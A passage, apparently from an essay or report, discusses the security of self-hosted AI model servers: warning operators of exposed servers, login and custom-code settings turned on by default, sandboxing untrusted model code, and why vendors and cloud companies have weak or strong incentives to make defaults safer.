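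Warning operators individually would probably help some of them, but the website trials suggest that many would not respond. An exposed server may not have a website with contact details, so the warning might have to go through the cloud company that rents out the machine. In the 2016 trial, warnings sent through hosting companies worked no better than those sent by other routes, and they had the lowest success rate for script flaws. But instead of just forwarding an email, a cloud company could show the warning on the page where the customer manages the server, or require a login from the start.

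A cloud company could test both warnings and default logins. It could warn a random half of the customers whose AI servers are already open to the internet, and separately add a login to a random half of new one-click servers. Outside scans three months later would show how many servers in each group were exposed. The company should also record how many customers removed the login, and ask them why.

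### What safe defaults cost users

Requiring a login is a nuisance for a student who runs a model on a laptop that nobody else can reach, and it could break other programs that connect to the model without one. Blocking custom code can cause more trouble, because a model with a new design may not load at all. Developers in the online discussions complained that some commercial hosting services would not run such models. Some public leaderboards also forbid the setting that allows custom code, so developers looked for workarounds.

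These drawbacks depend on how often the default interferes with normal use. Ollama could require a login only when the owner opens the server to other computers, and the student would never notice. Few models on Hugging Face need custom code, so keeping it off by default has no effect on most users. For the rest, the software could limit permission to one version of one model, so that users would not also approve the author's later uploads.

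Siddiq and colleagues would go further and have platforms isolate untrusted code by default. This would be harder to build, and some models might run more slowly or not at all. But it wouldn't depend on anyone receiving, opening or believing a warning, and it would protect both people who turn on the setting without understanding it and those who understand it but have no alternative.

The company that sets a product's default settings may have little reason to make them safer. Easy installation attracts users, while the harm from an exposed server falls on its owner and anyone whose data it holds. Cloud companies have a somewhat stronger incentive, since a customer billed for somebody else's use of a model is likely to complain to them.
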